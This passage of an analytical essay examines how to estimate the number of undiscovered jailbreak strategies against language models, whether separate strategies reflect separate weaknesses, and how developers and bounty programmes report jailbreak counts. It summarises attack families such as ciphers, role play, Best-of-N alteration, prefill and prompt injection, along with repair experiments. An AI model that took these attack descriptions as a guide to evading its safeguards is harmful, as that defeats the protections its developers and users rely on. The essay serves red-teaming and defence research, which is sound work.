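Counting attacks instead gives a total of 5, with none left to discover. This result was inevitable because the search kept only templates that worked in at least three scenarios, so no template could have just one or two attacks.

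The estimate of 11 illustrates the method but is weak evidence about the Arena, because five templates are far too few. The estimate would have been 9.5 if a second participant had found one of the four templates that only one participant found, and 6 if two of those four had each been found by a second participant.

Eriksson distinguishes between how much there is to discover and how much people will discover in a given time. The second is easier to estimate, and often more useful. With participants as the unit, the expected number of new finds from one more person is about *Q*₁/*m*. For the Arena's templates that is 4/464, or one new template for every 116 additional participants. If only people like the 50 most active participants have a realistic chance of finding one, the rate is closer to one for every 12 or 13 such people. An organiser could use these figures to decide whether another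 contest is worth the money.

Predictions of this kind are most reliable for a second contest no larger than the first. Eriksson notes that predictions for much larger contests require an extra assumption about how common the rare species are. Predictions can also fail completely if discoveries arrive in large groups. In one of Eriksson's examples, all the animals live in a single cave, so an expedition finds either none or all of them. Similarly, a new type of input to a model, such as speech or images, might make many strategies possible at once, with no sign of them in the earlier data.

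Contests can record the data Chao2 needs. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that LLMail-Inject's attacks can be grouped by team, which reduces the correlation between families of attacks.

### Attackers learn from their results

Someone who finds that faking the model's reasoning works in one scenario will try it in the next. The likely attacks therefore change during the contest, and successful strategies soon stop being rare.

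Fuzzers such as AFL also learn, building new inputs from old ones that reached new parts of the program. Böhme tested the species formulas on AFL by running it on six programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates became less biased and more precise as the number of tests grew, even though AFL adapts.

Later work by Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), found that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for fuzzers that learn, because the chance of reaching a particular error rises as the fuzzer improves. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) describes a method by Liyanage and colleagues that allows for this bias. It reduced the average error in predicting when a fuzzer would reach a target by 35% to 77%. Even so, *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*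 (2025) proposes new tests of whether species formulas reliably estimate how much of a program a fuzzer could reach.

These corrections rely on knowing how the fuzzer chooses its next input, but nobody has a comparable description of how a person chooses the next jailbreak.

Prize rules can distort these estimates further. In the example with 27 strategies, suppose the six people whose strategies appeared only once each submit a second copy to earn more points. Now no strategy has appeared exactly once and nine have appeared twice. The estimated chance of a new strategy falls from 1.2% to zero and the estimated total falls from 33 to 27, although nobody has learned anything about the model. Counting participants instead of submissions prevents this, but a prize for unusual attacks could still raise the estimate by encouraging people to avoid each other's strategies.

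Judging errors usually raise the estimate too, because a mistaken success can end up in a category of its own. If three of the six one-off strategies were judging errors, the corrected estimate would be 24 + 9/6 = 25.5 instead of 33. Errors in the other direction, where a real success is judged a failure, hide strategies altogether. Böhme makes a similar point about software, where guarantees cover only the kinds of flaw the testing tools can recognise.

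### People who never met can still copy each other

Asking participants to work alone doesn't make their ideas independent. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) recruited 92 people to get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5. Half rated themselves as knowledgeable about jailbreaking and half as novices. The researchers gave them no examples of jailbreaks and told them not to communicate with one another.

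Of the 46 self-rated experts, 41 imitated known jailbreak prompts. The paper gives this as 95.3%, but 41 of 46 is 89%. Many of them reused phrases and character names from prompts already circulating online. The novices were less successful overall, but their prompts were more varied. Some novices presented a fake story as a way to protect someone, a pattern the researchers had not seen in 448 prompts collected from the internet.

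Shared sources make popular strategies appear more often and unusual ones less often. The formulas would then tend to underestimate how many strategies remain undiscovered, because participants had searched only a narrow range. Inviting more experts might not help much. The study involved one request and one old model, so it can't show how much today's professional red-teamers copy, but it suggests recruiting people with different backgrounds and reporting their results separately.

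### When the defences change

The formulas also assume a fixed pool of possible discoveries, but developers repair models while attackers are still at work, and the mix of attacks shifts. In the *BrowseSafe++* data, role manipulation rose from 21.4% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026.

Some flaws only become reachable after a developer has fixed others. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a bug to a closed door that hides any bugs behind it. They argue that the hidden bugs can't affect more users than the door does, because every user has to pass through it first. This works for ordinary users, who follow the same routes before and after the repair, but attackers change their routes. If a developer blocks role play, everyone who would have used it can switch to something else, and strategies that were once too much trouble may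 become common. An estimate that was low before the repair may therefore not be low afterwards.

Testers who stop as soon as the estimate looks good introduce another bias, since a lucky run can end the test early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound on the probability of an unseen failure that remains valid however often the testers check it. The method still treats the test cases as independent draws from one distribution.

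### Comparing two teams

Capture-recapture instead estimates the total from the overlap between separate searches. Suppose one red team finds 12 strategies, another finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, so it may have found about 60% of all strategies, which suggests a total of 12/0.6 = 20. The two teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 would remain undiscovered.

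If both teams read the same forum, they might have 8 strategies in common instead of 6. The estimated total then falls to 12 × 10/8 = 15, and the search looks almost complete because the teams have already found 14. Teams that deliberately divide the work overlap less, which makes the estimate too high.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows that capture-recapture estimates can be badly wrong when the sources share blind spots. The study estimated how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from its logs. With two logs that lost records during the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 test runs. Adding a different kind of evidence, a record of what the agent had changed, raised this to 269 of 277. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults. The method also failed in simulations where the missing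 records differed in kind from the others, and its output showed no sign of the failure.

Two human red teams with the same training may resemble the two logs. A human team and an automated attacker would probably make a better pair, but only if the attacker had not learned its strategies from the same public prompts as the human team. Some automated attackers can't discover strategies outside a fixed list. AutoPI, for example, works through Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy and stops at its first success in each scenario, so the techniques it finds depend partly on the order in which it tries them.

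### How often do people rediscover software flaws?

Security researchers have measured a similar overlap to decide whether governments should keep newly found software flaws secret. Secrecy protects people only briefly if others soon find the same flaw. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) studied more than 200 privately held flaws and ways of exploiting them, and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 reported flaws and estimated that people rediscover 15% to 20% within a year.

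RAND examined flaws from a private collection, while the other study used flaws publicly reported in widely studied products such as browsers and Android, where many people search the same code. The rediscovery rate depends on who is searching and where, as well as on how many flaws exist.

These figures are relevant to an old dispute over whether software flaws are sparse or dense. If flaws are sparse, different people often find the same ones, and each repair removes a noticeable share of those that remain. If flaws are dense, two people rarely find the same one, and an attacker who loses one can find another. A low rediscovery rate is consistent with dense flaws, but also with a small number of flaws that are each very hard to find.

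The same ambiguity applies to jailbreaks. Only one of the Arena's five universal templates was found by more than one participant. That might mean that many such templates remain undiscovered, or that participants concentrated on different scenarios and seldom looked for templates that worked across them. This 20% rediscovery rate also can't be compared with a yearly rate, because the contest lasted three weeks.

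### No one seems to have tried it on jailbreaks

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an estimate of the number of undiscovered jailbreak strategies using Good–Turing, Chao1, Chao2 or capture-recapture. The closest work covers AI failures in general, as in the paper on unknown unknowns, or other security problems. Theodoro cites a 2026 preprint by Hirashima that uses capture-recapture to estimate how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is.

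A first attempt to estimate undiscovered jailbreak strategies could use LLMail-Inject, whose submissions are public. Researchers could fix a list of strategies, label the first half of the submissions from the contest's first phase, and predict how many new strategies would appear in the second half. They could repeat this with coarser and finer lists, and with teams instead of emails as the unit. The second phase, which had updated defences, would be a harder test. If the predictions failed even within the first phase, there would be little reason to trust an estimate of the total.

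## Does each distinct strategy point to a separate weakness?

A developer who learns that 20 strategies broke a model might conclude that 20 repairs lie ahead. That conclusion depends on two premises:

1. Versions of the same strategy fail together, so a repair that stops one stops the others.
2. Different strategies fail separately, so a repair that stops one leaves the others working.

If each strategy exploited exactly one weakness and no two strategies shared a weakness, the number of strategies would equal the number of weaknesses. The count is too low when one strategy exploits several weaknesses, and too high when several strategies exploit the same one. Even with some of these exceptions, counting strategies can still be justified, because the count only has to track the remaining weaknesses better than the number of successful submissions does.

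### Do versions of one strategy fail together?

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a defender can learn from a single example. They used six strategies, including PAIR, ciphers, and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Their most effective defence retrained a filter that reads prompts before the model does:

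1. Take one successful example of each strategy.
2. Have a language model write 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. Retrain the filter on the examples, the imitations and some harmless queries.
4. Set the filter's threshold so that it blocks harmless queries about as often as before.

Averaged over three models, this cut the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for altered versions. For instance, the altered cipher attack put the request in Morse code, while the filter's earlier examples used only a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes.

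The first premise held up well, but only because of the imitations. Without them, the retrained filter let through about 12% of attacks across both test sets, compared with 1.3% when it had the full number of imitations. Another defence, which wrote text-matching rules, did well on attacks of the same kind, but its performance dropped much more on the altered ones. Whether versions of a strategy fail together therefore depends partly on how broad the developer's fix is.

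The experiment doesn't test the second premise, because the filter had learned from examples of all six strategies. Some of the altered attacks also used techniques from other strategies. For example, one version of Crescendo, which leads the model towards a forbidden topic over several messages, was encoded, and the filter had already learned from encoded requests. Some of the 93.6% may therefore be due to an example of a different strategy.

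In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) studied much closer copies. For each of four small open models, they collected 50 prompts that had produced a harmful answer. From each one, they generated 19 variants (ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with different punctuation, capitals or spelling) and ten harmless prompts that shared its structure or its alarming words. They tried four repair methods that push a model's internal activity towards refusal while it runs. The table gives the results for two.

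| Model | Harmful prompts refused: no repair | AlphaSteer | AST | Harmless prompts not refused: no repair | AlphaSteer | AST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1% | 92.5% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 94.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2% | 73.2% | 89.9% | 99.2% | 95.8% | 63.2% |
| Llama 8B | 31.2% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 97.1% | 73.8% | 47.8% |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2% | 65.8% | 87.1% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 28.4% |

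Every original prompt had worked, yet the models refused 18% to 40% of the harmful prompts before any repair, so close copies don't always succeed together. With AlphaSteer, Gemma refused almost none of the harmless prompts but only about two-thirds of the harmful ones. With AST, it refused more of the harmful prompts but also more than 70% of the harmless ones.

The two failures that the paper prints are plain harmful requests, with no role play or cipher, so these results are better evidence about rewording than about strategies. They still count against the idea that near-duplicates always succeed or fail together.

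The hardest case for the first premise is an attack that consists only of variation. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes a method that makes random changes to a request, such as odd capital letters and scrambled spelling, and keeps sending new versions until one works. With up to 500 versions per request, it succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o, 22 times the rate for resending the request unchanged. The researchers found no significant relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the request. They also gave models lists of successful and failed versions, and the models' answers identified no difference between them. Successful text prompts worked again only about 30% of the time when the researchers resent them.

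A label such as "random alteration" might cover thousands of weaknesses, since blocking one altered text leaves the rest, or only one, if a filter that restored normal spelling stopped them all. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a later analysis of the same attack, describes each request by the share of its alterations that work. If that share is *p*, the attacker's chance of success within *K* attempts is roughly 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, the formula from the first section. This estimate doesn't require sorting the alterations into kinds. For an attack like this one, the success rate is probably more useful to a developer than any count.

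### Does repairing one strategy leave the others working?

Researchers can test the second premise by leaving a strategy out of the repair and checking whether the repair stops it anyway. Several recent defences stopped attacks that were not in their training data.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words. It rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when human-written jailbreaks and computer-generated character strings were added. Training on the human-written jailbreaks alone gave 98.3%, and training on the character strings alone gave 97.2%. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) covers attacks that extract a developer's hidden instructions. Its detector was trained on three of four families of these attacks and caught 99.98%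 of attacks from the fourth, averaged over the four possible choices. In *BASIS* (2026), detectors trained on one of six types of prompt injection also recognised the other five.

By the repair test, several families share a weakness if one repair stops attacks from all of them, however different they look. But the last two detectors may work by recognising what the attacks have in common rather than the strategy each one uses. All the leakage attacks target the same hidden instructions, and every prompt injection puts an instruction where none belongs.

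*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports the opposite result for Llama Guard, a widely used filter. Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 plain harmful prompts but did substantially worse on jailbreaks that encoded the requests, hid them in code or wrapped them in a template. It had trained on prompts much like the plain ones. One version of AttentionSwitch had too, yet it handled the other families well. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and attacks, but it suggests that whether strategies share a weakness can depend on the type of repair, since one type may fix them together while another needs separate work for each.

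*Understanding Jailbreak Success* comes closest to a direct test. For each jailbreak type, the researchers averaged the difference between a model's internal activity with and without the jailbreak. They then subtracted this average while the model answered prompts that used other jailbreak types. All the test prompts had succeeded on every model before the subtraction.

The attack types included personas, poems, split-up requests and meaningless character strings. A correction derived from a short list of writing rules left fewer than 1% of the attacks working on each of four models. The least effective correction left 13.9% working on one of them. Random corrections of the same size left 57% to 71% working, so disturbing the model explains some of the drop, but far from all of it. This is strong evidence against the second premise for those models, which date from 2023 and early 2024. However,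 the main tables cover only jailbreaks, so a correction that made a model refuse everything would also score well.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, infer instead that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features of the prompt. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether an attack would succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on methods they had seen, and more than 80% of the time on three of the five models. When the researchers left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn, accuracy on the missing method typically averaged below 70% and often fell below chance. A Mistral model with little safety training was the exception.

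Both findings can be true. A correction can stop two attacks that work for different reasons, just as a filter on the model's replies can stop attacks that share only their result. The probes show that the attacks differ inside the model, but not how many repairs those differences require. The correction experiment is more relevant to a developer's workload.

### New names for old parts

Strategies may also overlap because attackers reuse one another's techniques. The Déjà Vu taxonomy, which Song and colleagues used to generate prompts, comes from research on whether new jailbreaks mostly recombine known skills. Damianakis and Psounis translate other researchers' categories into their own, which provides some evidence that named attacks share parts. One earlier scheme splits six published attacks (CipherChat, MultiJail, ArtPrompt, DrAttack, CodeAttacker and QueryAttack) between two types,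 "flaw-based" and "strategy-based". Damianakis and Psounis put all six under obfuscation because each disguises the request, for example by using a cipher, another language, ASCII art or code, or by splitting it into fragments.

An evaluator who counted names would get six strategies, although all six belong to the same class. But one repair might not stop everything in that class, since a filter that decodes ciphers might miss a request in another language. The parts that attacks share suggest which repairs to try first, but evaluators have to test each repair to learn how many attacks it stops.

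### Do different attacks find the same weak spots?

FAR.AI's random and expert-built variants succeeded in much the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues take this as evidence that the expert found no new kinds of weakness, but the correlation doesn't show why the attacks succeeded. If a model has strong safeguards for biology and weak ones for cybersecurity, almost any two sets of attacks will do worse in biology. Both sets also drew on the same 67 primitives, so neither could reveal a weakness that those primitives can't exploit. To find out whether two strategies share a weakness, the researchers would need to compare which requests each one gets through within a single domain.

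A change between two versions of Grok suggests that some weaknesses depend on the subject of the request and are shared by many strategies. The expert's variants included ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 but none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Some of the ten may have fallen just below the 75% threshold, especially since the judge missed a third of the biology successes in the validation sample. But the pattern is what we would expect if xAI had added a safeguard for biology, and a count of strategies would not show that such a fix was possible.

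### One refusal signal or several?

Researchers study model internals to learn whether different jailbreaks interfere with the same mechanism. Much of this work uses a refusal direction, which is a model's average internal activity on harmful requests that it refuses minus its average on harmless requests. Adding this direction to the model's activity tends to make the model refuse, and removing it tends to make the model comply.

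Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, measured this signal under six jailbreaks, including PAIR, persuasion and computer-generated strings. All six weakened it, by up to 83%. Removing it directly made four models comply much more often, so the signal helps cause refusal.

They then tried a repair that didn't target any particular strategy:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
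2. Remove it, along with any directions found earlier.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests without them.
4. Repeat, so that the model learns several independent ways to refuse.

The six attacks succeeded against the repaired models 1.6% of the time on average, 90% to 97% less often than against the original models. The repaired models still answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average. By the repair test, the six strategies mostly exploited one weakness, the models' dependence on a single signal.

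Other work finds a more complicated mechanism. According to *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues proposed a single refusal direction in 2024, and in 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the signal that a request is harmful from the signal to refuse it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal in place, so a repair that strengthens a model's recognition of harm might not stop it.

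In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) show how the same model can seem to have one refusal mechanism or many. They computed directions for 11 types of refusal, covering reasons such as harm, missing information and things the model can't do. The directions clearly differed, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 and some close to 0. But pushing the model along any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in almost the same way. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, while some other types of refusal continued at rates of roughly 30% to 50%. The researchers found that the refusal types share a core set of components, and that additional components mostly affect how the model refuses.

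These are types of refusal, not types of jailbreak, but the finding explains why we can't tell how many weaknesses there are by counting directions. Two directions can be far apart and still have the same effect on whether the model complies with a harmful request.

Some attacks seem to need their own repair. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no single direction that controlled refusal under this attack, and adding the best candidate restored no refusals at any strength. *ASGuard* (2025) repaired a much narrower problem, in which a model answers a harmful request if it is rephrased in the past tense. It first traced the attack to particular attention heads. After the repair, ten of these heads no longer appeared in the reconstructed pathway and one remained.

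The same attack can also work differently on different models. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares the likely openings of a model's reply with and without an attack. Nine attack methods produced risky openings on three models. On Gemma 4, 75.6% of these openings had not been likely before the attack. On Qwen 3.8, the largest group (56.7%) had already been likely but became risky only in the attacked conversation. A repair that removes one cause on Gemma might therefore do little on Qwen, even if the same strategies succeed on both.

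### What can transfer between models show?

Researchers often take an attack that works on many models as evidence of a shared weakness. After the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues reran up to 2,679 successful attacks on each of the 13 contest models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 44% to 81% of tries against the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and never on Claude Opus 4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a similar pattern in the earlier Agent Red Teaming challenge, where attacks that worked on more robust models generally carried over to weaker ones, and models from the same developer tended to share vulnerabilities.

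Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental flaws in how models follow instructions. That may be right, but attacks that beat robust models would transfer more often than attacks that beat weak ones even without a common flaw. Suppose ten attacks have strengths from 1 to 10. Attacks of strength 3 or more beat a weak model, and only those of strength 9 and 10 beat a robust one. Both attacks that beat the robust model also beat the weak one, so their transfer rate is 100%. Only two of the eight that beat the weak model also beat the robust one, a rate of 25%. These rates follow from the attacks' strengths alone, whatever makes each attack work. A strong attack might combine several tricks, with a different one succeeding on each model.

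*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that, across 20 open models, attacks transferred better from one model to another if they were strong on the first and if the two models represented text similarly. This favours a shared cause, but leaves open how many causes there are.

Successful attacks often failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. The Claude and GPT attacks succeeded again at least half the time. A 44% transfer rate could therefore be close to the attacks' success rate if repeated on Opus itself, so it would be a mistake to treat each failed transfer as evidence of a different weakness.

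*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses a measure that allows for this randomness:

1. Divide each prompt's results on the first model into two halves.
2. Use one half to pick the tenth of prompts that worked best.
3. Use the other half to estimate how vulnerable the first model is to those prompts.
4. Divide the second model's vulnerability to them by that estimate.

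A ratio of 1 means the prompts work as well on the second model as on the first. The average ratio was 0.931 for pairs with the same training data and 0.918 for pairs with different data, so shared data made little difference to how well the strongest prompts transferred.

Even a perfect transfer study would not test the two premises, because it tests whether one attack works on two models, while the premises concern two attacks on one model. The data could still help if researchers compared strategies with each other. Two strategies that succeed and fail on the same models, after adjusting for overall strength, are better candidates for a shared weakness than two whose results are unrelated. The evidence would be stronger if both stopped working when a developer made one known change.

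### Repairing one cluster and retesting the rest

The evidence so far supports counting strategies instead of submissions as a rough guide, because one well-designed repair can stop most versions of a strategy. It doesn't support reading 20 strategies as 20 weaknesses. For a particular model, a developer could find the number by extending the repair test to whole clusters:

1. Group the successful attacks into clusters, and set aside half of each for testing.
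2. For every cluster, repair a separate copy of the system, using the same method and amount of data.
3. Run the test attacks from all clusters on every copy and on the original system.
4. Include a sham repair, such as a random change of the same size.
5. Test harmless prompts that resemble the attacks.
6. Group the clusters according to which repairs stop them.

Each attack needs several runs. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 70% chance of failing once even if nothing has been repaired, but only about a 4% chance of failing nine times in a row. The harmless prompts should be similar to the attacks, because general tests can miss the damage a repair does. In Canesse and colleagues' experiments, one repair lowered Gemma's score on a broad knowledge test by only 0.5 percentage points, but the share of harmless prompts similar to the attacks that Gemma accepted fell by 22 points.

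Suppose a contest produced 500 successful submissions in four clusters, and the developer counts a cluster as stopped if its success rate falls below 10%. These are invented results:

| Copy of the system | Fiction | Persona | Cipher | Translation | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 2% |
| Sham repair | 56% | 47% | 38% | 37% | 3% |
| Repair for fiction | 3% | 5% | 38% | 39% | 3% |
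| Repair for personas | 4% | 2% | 39% | 38% | 3% |
| Repair for ciphers | 58% | 49% | 1% | 35% | 2% |
| Repair for translation | 57% | 48% | 4% | 2% | 3% |

Fiction and personas share a weakness, since the repair for either one stops both. The translation repair also stops ciphers, but the cipher repair leaves translation working. Under the CVE Program's test, translation and ciphers are separate flaws because the developer can fix ciphers without fixing translation, so there are three weaknesses. But two repairs, one for fiction and one for translation, stop all four clusters. The developer should report both numbers along with the repairs, since other repairs might give different numbers.

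The stored attacks can't show what happens when attackers adapt to a repair, so they should also get a fresh attempt at each copy. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have easily bypassed defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

In this one model, the number of strategies (four) is much closer to the number of weaknesses (three) than the number of submissions (500) is, but that doesn't show that strategy counts are better for comparing models. If every model had about 170 successful submissions per weakness, submission counts would also rank the models perfectly. To test the general claim, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on perhaps ten models, with equal numbers of attempts against each, and check whether successful strategies or successful submissions better predict which models need the most repairs.

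## How do developers and evaluators report distinct jailbreaks?

Developers and outside testers publish many figures about jailbreaks, but few are counts of strategies. Most are counts of reports from red-teamers, attacks that pass some threshold, entries in a catalogue, or requests that the model refused.

### Counting reports

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, invited 405 people to attack a model guarded by two filters, one for users' messages and one for the model's replies. About 183 actively took part. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The headline figure of "over 3,000" hours comes from the bottom of that range.

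Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, and the researchers scored each by how many questions had answers that counted. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. No report included answers that counted for all ten questions, and nine included them for more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as those from the model without safeguards, no report included them for more than five.

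The researchers also grouped the results by person and by question. By the stricter standard, the best participant answered six questions across all their reports. By the looser standard, more than 30 reports worked on the easiest question and only four on the hardest.

None of these figures is a count of strategies, but the researchers named two that dominated the most severe reports. Some participants reworded the question until it looked harmless. Others got the model to give very long replies, which were likely to mention enough of the points on the scoring list. The researchers concluded that both strategies mainly exploited the grading. The most severe reports therefore contained fewer distinct strategies than their number suggests, and a better judge might have rejected many of them without any change to the filters.

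A programming error let participants see up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter had flagged a reply, so one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The researchers didn't count the error as a failure of the filters, but it fits the definition of a weakness better than most jailbreaks do, because correcting the code removes it.

### One demonstration, several totals

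In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get an improved version to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post on the demonstration, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats, and four got answers to all eight.

Anthropic judged that one of the four participants had a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's jailbreak borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and change the prompt considerably for some questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* explains that the other two had each used several jailbreaks. Anthropic also listed four kinds of strategy that had worked well: ciphers, role play, harmless substitutes for suspicious words, and prompt injection.

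The same week therefore produced four complete successes, one universal jailbreak (two if the borderline case counts), at least six individual jailbreaks, and four named kinds of strategy. Anthropic didn't change the filters during the demonstration, so all these totals are for the same target.

### Counting attacks above a threshold

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per query, because some systems had faced far more red-teaming than others. It defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got more than five of eight questions answered.

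| Safeguards | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for messages and replies | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads messages and replies together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| A cheap filter that refers suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Production version, which also uses the model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

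The rates fall, but they are based on very few vulnerabilities. If the first two systems were equally easy to break and each discovery were independent of the others, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the second system. The same calculation gives about 15% for the first and last systems. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks before testing the last two systems, which makes the rates even harder to compare.

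The definition covers any attack above the threshold and has no rule for merging similar ones, so the 13 vulnerabilities may include several versions of one idea. The researchers designed the combined filter to deal with two classes of attack on the old filters. One scatters fragments of a harmful request across a longer text, and the other has the model disguise its reply. If all 13 vulnerabilities belonged to these classes, the same results could count as 13 attacks, two strategies or one weakness.

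No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the third system to answer all eight questions. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. A reader who saw only the programme's count of zero would think the system safer than Anthropic knew it to be.

### Eleven jailbreaks, two, or none

The published figures for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, differ even more. SC Media reports the results of two bounty programmes described in the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests. A public programme with about 100,000 attempts found no universal jailbreaks and two that worked only on particular tasks. A private one with 2,000 submissions found none. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5 (2026) concludes that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult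 (though not impossible)".

Within days, Hall (2026) reported 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*. Hall writes for 0DIN, a bounty company that runs its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. The 11 is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished. In the same kind of test, 0DIN had found 130 jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 that worked on Opus 4.8.

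These results are compatible. A catalogue entry can be a jailbreak that unlocks something minor, and Hall gives neither the reach of the 11 nor the number of strategies behind them. FAR.AI counted only universal variants when it reported zero for the same model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, so the study's size comes mostly from the number of requests.

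People can also disagree about whether something is a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

The most consequential finding was a single narrow one. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says that the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. It classed the jailbreak as minor, because the technique had only unlocked routine defensive work that the filters block as a precaution. (Hall instead attributes the government's action to a different jailbreak that had spread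 online.)

### Rerunning old attacks

After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter and found that it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The US institute CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. This account is more informative than an announcement that a jailbreak has been fixed, but it covers only one technique.

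OpenAI also tests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, according to its safety overview of the model. OpenAI's account of the work leading to Astra reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't show how many distinct strategies produced the requests that got through.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested OpenAI's safeguards. AISI contributed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, according to a second-hand summary, BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

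| Source | Unit | Result | What happened to old attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | report | none of 113 answered all ten questions | researchers ran a tenth of the programme's queries on improved filters |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | attack above a threshold | 13, 2, 5 and 1 | people attacked each system afresh |
| Anthropic, on the Amazon report | technique | 1 | new filter blocked it in over 99% of cases |
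| Hall | catalogue entry | 130, 91 and 11 | 0DIN reruns them on every new model |
| OpenAI | share of requests refused | 91.5% | OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier tests |
| BrainAI Pro, on AISI | report | more than a dozen | OpenAI measured new monitoring against AISI's universal jailbreaks |

Rerunning a catalogue of known jailbreaks takes little work and gives every model the same test, but developers can train against those jailbreaks. A fall from 130 to 11 shows that old jailbreaks have stopped working, but not how hard it would be to find a new one.

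### Who decides what is a duplicate?

Organisers write bounty rules to decide whom to pay, and the rules affect what anyone can count afterwards. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a bounty at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model. They submitted 200 reports in two days. A panel of researchers from the model's safety programme judged every report, and participants could argue their case in person.

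The panel wanted evidence of systematic flaws, where the model regularly failed to behave as its documentation promised, but many participants sent single prompts that had worked once. The panel introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 bounty for systematic flaws. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks for $50 each, so at the end of the first day the panel stopped paying the smaller bounty for jailbreaks.

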